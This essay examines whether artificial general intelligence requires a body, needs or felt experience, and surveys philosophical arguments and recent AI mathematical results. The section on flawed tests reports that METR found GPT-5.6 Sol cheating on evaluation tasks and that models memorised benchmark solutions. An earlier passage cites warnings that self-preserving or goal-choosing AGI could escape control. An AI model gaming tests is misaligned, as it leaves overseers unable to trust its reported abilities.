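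One may doubt that dying in a simulation puts anything at stake, since characters in computer games do it all the time. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes internal readings that directly influence what a machine does from those it merely reports. The battery symbol on a phone's screen is mostly a report, while a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low is regulating itself. But a flat battery does the vacuum cleaner no lasting harm. Heylighen makes this point about robots in general, because their bodies are mostly hard, inert material that needs only electricity, whereas an organism falls apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself.

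Needs of this kind might not contribute much to intelligence. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), which designs agents for household work, argues that signals such as hunger are too reactive to settle a conflict between long-term aims like achievement and pleasure. Its agents instead have seven values, with weights that set how much each one counts for each agent. These values are again assigned goals, and they fill the role that survival was supposed to fill.

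There are also reasons not to build machines that put their own survival first. Roli and colleagues warn that an AGI that chose its own goals might be impossible to control. Man and colleagues admit that self-preserving robots pose obvious risks, but hope that such machines could learn empathy. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) suggests that mortal robots might come to care for others by treating them as part of an extended self, which would help in looking after old people.

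Full autopoiesis is much further off than a robot that protects its battery. Jaeger says it would require a program that makes its own hardware, which would require new kinds of computer and far more adaptable materials. He doubts anyone will manage this soon, if ever. But he accepts that computers can simulate self-producing processes, and predicts that if AGI ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory. The lack of autopoiesis is therefore a practical obstacle for machines in general, even if he is right that ordinary computer programs can never have it.

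Jaeger could still object that a machine's needs would not be its own, because engineers had chosen them. But people don't choose to feel hunger either. They inherited it from ancestors shaped by natural selection. Jaeger argues that an organism's goals arise from how it maintains itself now, whatever its ancestry. If so, the goals of a machine that really rebuilt its own parts would also arise from how it maintained itself, whoever had made the first such machine.

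## Whether intelligence needs felt experience

A machine that rebuilt its own parts would have needs, but it might feel nothing when they went unmet, whereas an animal that needs food feels hungry. Many people doubt that a machine could feel hunger or anything else, and some conclude that no machine could be generally intelligent.

That conclusion needs another premise, because intelligence and consciousness are different things. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses "intelligence" for what a system can do and "consciousness" for whether it feels like anything to be that system. An ant that learns its way home across a desert behaves intelligently whether or not it feels anything. A newborn baby probably feels a great deal and can do very little. Applied to felt experience, the master argument runs:

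1. No machine can have felt experience.
2. At least one of the abilities that make up general intelligence requires felt experience.
3. So no machine can have full general intelligence.

The best-known recent critics of machine consciousness defend the first premise but offer little support for the second.

### Recent arguments against conscious machines

Seth defends a version of biological naturalism that says only living things, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Engineers can separate software from hardware, as Jaeger also stressed, but Seth doubts that anyone could separate a mind from a brain in the same way. For example, nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by drifting through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it in an unmanageable number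 of places. Some of the electrical pulses that neurons send also seem to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so signalling and staying alive are partly the same activity.

Seth also suggests why feelings might depend on life. On his account, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive, and our experience is its best guess about what causes them. Some of these predictions are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep it in a safe state. Emotions, which feel good or bad, may be how people experience this regulation. Seth does not claim to have refuted computational functionalism, and he thinks conscious machines become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

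He is much more open to machine intelligence. Because intelligence is "broadly about doing", he thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may count as the real thing. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) calls existing AI systems "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways". He also raises the possibility that some forms of intelligence depend on living material and can never be adequately simulated. But the obstacle would then be what the material does, and someone would still have to show that feeling plays any part in that.

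In October 2026, Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in *Nature*. They grant that language models mimic thought and feeling with uncanny skill, but hold that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. If they are right, a system can be intelligent without experience, which counts against the second premise unless more advanced intelligence does require experience.

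Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that no program could be conscious, however complex it was. He starts from the standard account of how a physical object runs a computation. Suppose that a pocket calculator is in a physical state *p*, and that the laws of physics take it to another state, *p*′. It has computed 7 + 5 if some mapping *f* from physical states to abstract ones gives

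*f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p*′) = *A*′

where *A* is "7 + 5" and *A*′ is "12". Lerchner argues that this mapping is not inside the calculator. The same series of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of share prices, and only someone who already has the relevant concepts can settle which. He thinks people form concepts from experience, as they form the concept of red from seeing many red things. Consciousness therefore has to exist before computation can, so computation cannot produce it. Adding cameras and arms makes no difference, in his view, because the program still handles only numbers whose meaning people have fixed.

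The voltage example makes the mapping look more arbitrary than it usually is. A single fixed series of voltages can stand for almost anything, but a calculator also has to reach the right state for 7 + 6, 8 + 5 and every other sum, and far fewer mappings fit all of them. A functionalist can add that consciousness depends on this pattern of causes and effects, regardless of how anyone interprets it.

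Lerchner argues that programs are not conscious, but he does not think they will lack abilities. He writes that AI "flawlessly" simulates the rules by which people recombine concepts, and he expects AGI to be a "highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool". His argument doesn't cover every machine, since he allows that a synthetic system with the right physical make-up might be conscious.

### The Chinese room

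An older argument concerns understanding, which sounds much closer to intelligence. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to some researchers' claim that programs able to answer questions about stories literally understood them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program with stored information about restaurants could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this.

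Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. A rulebook in English tells him which symbols to hand back when he receives others, and he identifies them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his reasoning roughly as follows:

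1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

"Strong AI" here means the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know which symbol meant "hamburger". But this assumes that he would know if something in his head understood Chinese. Block and the philosopher David Cole argue that the case would be more like two people sharing one head, and that we can't infer anything about the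 Chinese speaker from the English speaker's ignorance. Jack Copeland makes a similar point with the example of catching a cricket ball, where parts of the brain solve equations that most players could not.

The robot reply is that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails. Searle first notes that this concedes his main point, because it makes understanding depend on more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and follows rules as before. A defender of the robot reply can again answer that the man's failure to understand doesn't show that the robot fails to understand.

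Whichever side of this dispute is right, Searle's argument cannot show that a program would answer badly, because he stipulates from the start that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. A general intelligence also has to learn, but the rulebook could include rules for adding to it. Searle says he has no objection, at least in this article, to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind. He also accepts that a machine can think, since he counts people as machines, and that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he claims that running a program is not sufficient to give it those powers.

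"Understanding" can mean the ability to explain, translate and apply what one has read, or something that also involves consciousness. Searle stipulates that the Chinese room has this ability. He links understanding closely to consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject that link can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

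### What consciousness might do

Seth himself allows that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. But anyone defending the second premise has to name an ability that general intelligence requires and that depends on consciousness. Knowing what red looks like is one candidate, but Mary's case left it doubtful that this knowledge would make anyone more intelligent. Combining information and acting flexibly are better candidates, because general intelligence clearly requires them.

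According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. A few items at a time enter a workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts them to all the other processes. We are conscious of the items that are broadcast. For example, people who are busy following a basketball game on film often fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. According to the theory, they miss the gorilla because only the players entered the workspace. Broadcasting also lets the brain use one process after another to carry out a task with several steps.

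An experiment published in 2009 by Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene supports this idea. They showed participants digits too briefly to be seen consciously. Participants could still do better than chance at adding two to the digit, or at judging whether it was larger than five. But when they had to add two and then compare the result with five, they could not link the steps without seeing the digit consciously.

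This is good evidence that consciousness accompanies linking steps in people, but not that linking steps requires consciousness. A one-line program can add two to a number and compare the result with five, and hardly anyone thinks the program is conscious. For any ability that machines already have, finding that consciousness accompanies it in people is likewise poor evidence that the ability requires consciousness.

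Global workspace theory is not a barrier to more complex abilities either, since engineers could build a workspace into a machine. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, points out that the evidence leaves two possibilities open. If a workspace is sufficient for consciousness in anything, the machine would be conscious and the first premise would be false. If a workspace produces consciousness only in organisms, the machine could broadcast information and act on it without feeling anything.

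Integrated information theory, which Tononi developed, gives even less support to the second premise. The theory identifies consciousness with how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, which depends on how the parts are physically connected, not on the program they run. In 2014 Tononi and two colleagues described two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that gave the same outputs over a limited number of steps. By the theory's measure, only the one with loops is conscious. The evidence does not yet decisively favour either theory. Scientific American reports that a direct contest between them in 2023 ended without a clear winner.

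### Kyambadde's apple

In his philosophy doctoral thesis, *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, Kyambadde (2023) uses flexible action to argue against the common idea that intelligence does not need feelings. He compares a person with a robot that fetches apples. The person feels hungry, sees an apple, remembers enjoying others and decides to eat it. The robot may make the same movements, but its designers decided what counts as an apple, why it should fetch one and how.

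Kyambadde concludes that feelings have two functions. They give an agent's thoughts a meaning that comes from the world instead of from a designer, and they let the agent control its own actions, so the credit for those actions belongs to the agent. He thinks leaving out these functions is risky, since every known example of general intelligence has feelings.

But Kyambadde thinks a machine could perform the same functions without feeling anything. He thinks feelings perform them through four properties: we can recognise a feeling, tell it from other feelings, experience it as continuous and notice when it becomes stronger or weaker. Physical states that nobody feels can have similar properties. The heat of an overheated laptop, for example, is detectable, differs from the laptop's other states, and rises and falls continuously. Kyambadde describes a simple artificial agent that uses such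 states to register its surroundings and choose what to do.

His evidence that the four properties are enough is mixed. He cites devices that let blind people "see" by touch or sound, which suggest that finding one's way about doesn't require any particular kind of feeling. But touches and sounds are felt too, so the devices don't show that a person could manage without feelings. He also cites plants, which respond to their surroundings in complex ways, apparently without experience, though biologists disagree about whether to call this intelligence. If he is right, engineers should copy what feelings do, and needn't settle whether the resulting machine feels anything. Even if he is wrong about the four properties, he has not identified an intellectual task that an unfeeling machine would fail.

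### Blindsight

People with blindsight seem to use visual information without visual experience. They have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part or all of their field of view. In the early 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues tested a patient known as DB, who had lost part of this cortex in an operation. When they asked him to guess about things in his blind field, he could point to spots of light and tell an X from an O much better than chance, although he insisted that he saw nothing. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues described TN, who had no working primary visual cortex on either side after two strokes. He walked down a corridor full of obstacles without bumping into any of them.

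Blindsight is much poorer than ordinary sight. Patients are usually bad at recognising objects and detecting detail, and they tend to use information from the blind area only when prompted to guess. A thirsty patient would normally not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. A defender of the second premise could take this to show that felt experience is necessary for using information on one's own initiative.

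Blindsight patients may instead do badly because they have less information, since the damage that removes their visual experience also removes much of the brain's equipment for analysing what the eyes receive. Block imagined a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself, so that he just knows there is an X on his left without any visual experience of it. No such patient exists, but the description seems to make sense. Unlike actual blindsight patients, machines can act on visual information without being prompted, as a driverless car does when it brakes for a pedestrian.

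The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight patients have faint and degraded visual experiences, which they hesitate to describe as seeing. If he is right, the cases don't show that people can perceive anything without experience. Even on the usual interpretation, DB and TN were conscious people who lacked one kind of experience, so their cases cannot show that a whole mind could work without any.

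### A duplicate that feels nothing

Philosophers have imagined a being, called a zombie, that does everything a person does but feels nothing. In 1978, Block gave the example of the population of China imitating a brain by telephone. Each person has a list of numbers and calls them whenever their phone rings, so that the pattern of calls matches the pattern of signals between someone's neurons. Block found it hard to believe that the network could be in pain when nobody in it was. Yet if the network controlled a robot and the calls were fast enough, the robot would behave like the person whose brain the network copied.

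If such a duplicate is possible, no intellectual ability requires felt experience, because the duplicate has all the abilities without the experience. Functionalists deny that it is possible, because they think anything with the same functional organisation as a conscious person would also be conscious. If they are right, the argument against AGI still fails, because a machine with that organisation would have felt experience and the first premise would be false.

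Seth is wary of the zombie for a different reason. He thinks that imagining something the laws of nature may rule out tells us little about the actual world. In a related thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that give the same outputs as the originals for the same inputs, so the person's behaviour stays the same. Chalmers finds it implausible that consciousness would fade while behaviour did not change, so he concludes that it would remain. Lerchner replies that it would disappear, because the chips lack the living metabolism that he thinks experience requires. Both assume that the person's abilities would survive.

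The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao question that assumption. They argue that real chips could not match neurons exactly, because a neuron's activity also depends on its metabolism, electric fields and fine details of timing. The person's behaviour would therefore change. This is a serious objection to the thought experiment, but changed behaviour is not necessarily less intelligent. To rule out AGI, a critic would have to show that silicon always loses some ability and that no other design could supply it. If the critic's reason is that machines lack feeling, they would also have to show that the missing feeling caused the loss. Seth himself thinks it plausible that neither logic nor the laws of nature require consciousness and intelligence to go together.

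### What anyone can know about conscious machines

The first premise is also far from secure. McClelland thinks that nobody is in a position to say whether a sophisticated AI would be conscious. He imagines a "Challenger-AI", which works on the same principles as current AI but has every feature that scientists have proposed as a sign of consciousness, including a global workspace and flexible responses to competing goals. His argument is:

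1. We have no deep explanation of consciousness, one that tells us why a process comes with experience instead of happening unconsciously.
2. Without one, we cannot justify a verdict on whether Challenger-AI is conscious.
3. So we cannot justify a verdict.

McClelland accepts that scientists can draw cautious conclusions about experience in octopuses, because the evidence comes from organisms and an octopus is one. With AI, he says, the evidence hits an "epistemic wall". One might object that people often estimate probabilities without a deep explanation, and that a machine's having all these features should be some evidence that it has experiences. McClelland could reply that the features are evidence only if they indicate experience in silicon as they do in organisms, which is the point in dispute. His agnosticism concerns only what the machine feels, if anything, and people could test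 whether it can learn Karakalpak without settling that question.

Many researchers are less agnostic. In 2023, Schwitzgebel and 18 other researchers concluded that there are "no obvious technological barriers" to conscious AI on a wide range of mainstream views (Schwitzgebel, 2025), though Seth notes that the group assumed computational functionalism. *AI and Consciousness* also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 70% of whom expected AI consciousness by 2100.

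*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a smaller but more detailed survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025. It defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, which could include a simulated brain. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone will have created one by 2100. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 4 people who claimed no specific expertise, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups and networks concerned with digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find the idea plausible or important.

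The 90% estimate is about consciousness, so it is not evidence that AGI is possible. 89% of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, though Caviola and Saad caution that this may partly reflect confidence that AGI will come soon. If AGI required felt experience, the first digital mind would have to arrive no later than the first AGI. Anyone in that 89% who accepted this requirement would therefore have to expect both to arrive at the same time.

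## What AI has achieved without animal experience

Today's AI systems do a great deal of intellectual work without ever having gone hungry or grown up in a family. Their record therefore tests the premise that general intelligence requires animal-like experience.

Arguments for that premise usually claim that general intelligence requires some ability *A*, such as noticing what is relevant, and that *A* requires *E*, one of the five kinds of experience. If a system has *A* without *E*, the second claim is false. But one success refutes only the claim about that ability. A program that plays excellent chess without a body shows that chess doesn't require one, but doesn't show whether carpentry does.

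Failures are harder to interpret, because a system may fail for lack of training, computing power or a good method. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later a mathematician working with Claude proved it, although Claude still had no body. To show that a lack of *E* causes a failure, researchers would have to add *E*, keep everything else the same and see whether the system improves.

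Current language models lack needs and a childhood, and most have never controlled a robot. Many have trained on images, so their successes are weaker evidence that sensory input is unnecessary. Nobody knows whether they feel anything, but if a model proves a theorem, either proving theorems does not require feelings or machines can have them.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, argued that current models already have general intelligence. They start from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Such a system must perform strongly (depth) in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), whereas a pocket calculator is strong only in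 arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines as we judge each other. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that they understand something. We infer it from what they say and from the problems they solve, and we grow more confident as the evidence accumulates. Johnson, who described the article for the authors' university, lists three tiers of such evidence:

| Tier | Examples | Had leading models reached it by February 2026, according to Chen and colleagues? |
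|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few humans manage it |

On the first tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment in which judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.

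Chen and colleagues spend much of the article on what general intelligence does not require. It needn't be perfect, because people also have false memories and biases. It needn't cover every task, because no individual does. They answer the objection that models learn far more slowly than children with the example of two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. They answer the objection that models have no goals of their own by arguing that an oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

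### Hawking's body

Chen and colleagues argue that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence. They give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had motor neurone disease and for decades communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, but was no less intelligent as a result. They add that people would credit intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. In their view, people who say general intelligence requires a body apply this standard only to AI, out of anthropocentric bias.

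Hawking, however, had lived in a body all his life. He was 21 when doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease, so he had learned to walk, talk and handle objects as other children do, and he still saw, heard and ate afterwards. Will Conner raises this objection in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, complaining that the article treats Hawking almost like a brain in a vat. Like locked-in syndrome, Hawking's case shows that an adult can keep a powerful mind with very little movement. Dreyfus and Bakshi can accept that, since they are mainly concerned with how a mind acquires its abilities. A brain in a vat is no better as an example, because it presumably developed in a body too. AI models are better evidence than Hawking, because they have the abilities in question and never had a body to learn them with.

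Conner also doubts that bias explains why people say general intelligence requires a body. He thinks they say so because general intelligence involves responding to feedback from one's surroundings. That is a more serious reason, but responding to feedback doesn't require flesh or limbs. A coding agent does it when it runs a program, reads the error message and changes its approach.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues' definition shifts. They first define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss bodily tasks as anthropocentric. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the alien on the radio can't do it, however clever its messages are. Chen and colleagues could reply that they require only "almost all" cognitive tasks, or they could exclude motor control, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Either reply would be consistent, but it would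 make a body unnecessary by definition, and Hawking's example would add no support.

*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question more than the argument. Human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so a system can have it in one sense and lack it in another.

### Imitation and the real thing

Several critics replied that the models only imitate intelligence. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, calls the definition circular, because "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because a definition by performance can't separate intelligence from a good simulation of it, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't separate gold from pyrite. Feser thinks real intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.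 In people, these abilities produce skill in mathematics and science, but a machine might have the skill without the intelligence.

Feser compares AI developers to stage magicians. However good a trick is, we know it isn't magic because we know the magician uses ordinary methods. He thinks we likewise know that AI is not intelligent, because its programs respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. In his view, better training would only make the simulation more convincing.

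The comparison with a magician fails on the point that matters for AGI, because a machine's proof, like the simulated mathematician's, is a real proof and would hold up under any examination. A magician only seems to saw an assistant in half, as the audience would find if they examined the assistant. Feser may still be right that the machine grasps no meanings, but then he is describing what goes on inside it without identifying a task it must fail.

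The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, recalls the enormous look-up table that could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He infers that how a system works is evidence about whether it is intelligent. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder in a town full of people who make wax apples. This is sound advice about inferring intelligence from behaviour, but it is less relevant to a problem that nobody has solved, because whoever compiled the table would first have had to solve it.

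In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and language models only by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Scientists do not fully understand how human minds work, and they have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation for how people behave. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text, which Vannacci regards as a sufficient explanation of what the models do. He accepts that AGI may be possible in principle, but says that establishing it would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

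Explaining how a system works doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. If it did, no machine with a known mechanism could count as intelligent, however capable it was. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of signals between neurons, nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. The phrase "predicting text" describes what training rewards, but it doesn't explain how a network found a particular proof. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

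Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also object, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs the birds had never seen, but nobody infers from this that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. A difference in process matters to AGI only if it affects behaviour, and they cite an experiment in which it did. Humans and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models tended to give a confident answer. This counts against Chen and colleagues by their own standard, because practical reasoning includes recognising when one doesn't know.

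Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence because, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, AI's effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the systems can do.

Engineers design language models to produce the signs by which people recognise intelligence. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that it is circular to then cite those signs as evidence of intelligence. He recommends saying that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law, but he makes an exception for code. Code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He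 contrasts this with an account of police brutality and company for a lonely person, where the value of the words depends partly on who is speaking. A machine's lack of experience matters in those cases, but it doesn't follow that the machine would reason worse about policing.

### Leaked answers and flawed tests

Circularity is easier to show in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Landgrebe and Smith argue that these tests don't support claims of general ability.

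One problem is contamination, which occurs when a test's questions or answers end up in the training data. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess what it was, which seems hard to do without having seen the test. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every form of contamination.

The tests may also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was for a time a standard measure of leading models, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. A model's score could therefore be too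 high because it had memorised answers, or too low because the tests rejected correct ones.

Finally, developers optimise for the scores. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

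Models can also game tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number reliable.

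These problems weaken the expert tier of Chen and colleagues' evidence, especially the PhD-level questions with fixed answers. Olympiads are less vulnerable because their problems are new each year. But a faulty test can't show whether an ability is present or absent, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that the flaws don't support their thesis that AGI is impossible.

### Proofs that nobody had

By November 2026, AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems within three months, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have memorised the solutions.

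The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. It is about the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann proposed that all these other points lie on the line where the real part of *s* is ½. If so, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula is off by at most about 1.1 million.

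On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the earlier ones. A programmer could in theory cheat by proving a subtly different statement or adding an extra assumption. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists ruled out both the next day, and that several independently written programs also checked the reasoning.

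Over about six weeks, Alpöge guided the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the work. He has said that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he does not yet understand all of the proof. Because he took part, the result doesn't clearly show what a machine can do alone.

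A proof from the following week comes closer to being one. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 matrix, each is a sum of more than six billion products. Students learn a shortcut for the determinant whose number of steps grows only as the cube of the matrix's size, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists, a claim that specialists write as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of it on 23 November 2026, both with Lean versions. Anthropic's paper lists an internal Claude model as its author, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). The next day OpenAI released nine more papers, one of which proves that the number of steps needed to multiply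 two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n*^2.25, a question open since 1969. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) covers both days.

Landgrebe and Smith's complaints about benchmarks do not apply to these proofs. There was no existing answer to leak, and a model optimised to pass the check can do so only by producing a correct proof. Companies still report selectively, announcing successes and saying little about the problems their models failed to solve, so we can't infer from these proofs how often a model succeeds. But a single proof is enough to refute the claim that advanced mathematics requires a body, a childhood or needs of one's own.

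Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed earlier AI proofs as rapid recombinations of existing techniques. That description seems to fit OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which mathematicians found many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thinks the full proof uses "completely different ingredients", while his colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much is conceptually new. Mathematicians also build theories that explain *why* a statement is true, and it is not yet clear whether AI can do this. But most mathematicians have never founded a theory, so this is a demanding standard for general intelligence.

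The proofs count most strongly against general claims, such as that all thinking draws on bodily feeling. They count much less against Dreyfus, who allowed that computers could handle formal games, or Fjelland, who thought computers were confined to the idealised world of mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on sequences of words absent from their training material, and 17 million lines of new proof are evidence against that. But Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is what they call a logic system, and that their real concern is the open world.

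### Research without an answer key

AI systems do much worse at open-ended research, where they have to decide for themselves what is worth trying. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026) describes an experiment that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. AI agents took on the research questions of two human-written papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would for a conference, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

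The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers without help. They were bad at choosing which hypothesis was worth a week's work and at abandoning an approach that had failed. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly continued as before. Neither agent spent half its budget. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them hard to please.

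Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. The technologist Ramez Naam explains in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that in mathematics and much of programming, a machine can generate unlimited practice problems and check its own answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. No such check exists for whether a research question is worth asking. Someone who thinks intelligence needs feelings might instead compare AI to Damasio's patient Elliot, who reasoned well but could not decide what was worth doing, but Naam's explanation is simpler.

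The two explanations make different predictions about work done entirely on a computer. If the trouble is a lack of practice with clear feedback, success should vary from task to task and rise with training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Between March and October, their estimated success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, though they didn't gain a body or an emotional life in that time. These are the company's own estimates for fairly short tasks, and they don't show that agents will improve as much at choosing a good question.

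Human researchers learn to choose questions over years of projects, many of which fail. A machine may also need a history of doing research, but such a history isn't limited to animals.

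## Whether machines can be given the experience they lack

Even if general intelligence requires a certain kind of experience, that requirement rules out generally intelligent machines only if no machine can have the experience. The master argument's second premise, that no machine can, is least plausible for senses, bodies and life histories, because engineers already build machines that have some of each.

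### Senses

Machines already have plenty of sensory input. Cars and phones carry cameras, and some machines have radar, which no human has.

Touch is less developed in machines. Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo estimated in 1979 that about 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the palm and fingers of one human hand. π0.7, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, receives camera images and the positions of the robot's joints but no touch signals. It can still fold shirts and peel vegetables, so these tasks need less touch than one might expect. Threading a needle in poor light might need more. Denser artificial skin would have to be cheap and tough, but no known law of physics rules it out.

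People would still dispute whether a machine with good sensors really sees, or feels what it touches. Lerchner, who thinks no program can be conscious, would say it does not. But his argument is compatible with the machine receiving information from its sensors and using it to find a cup.

### From pictures to movements

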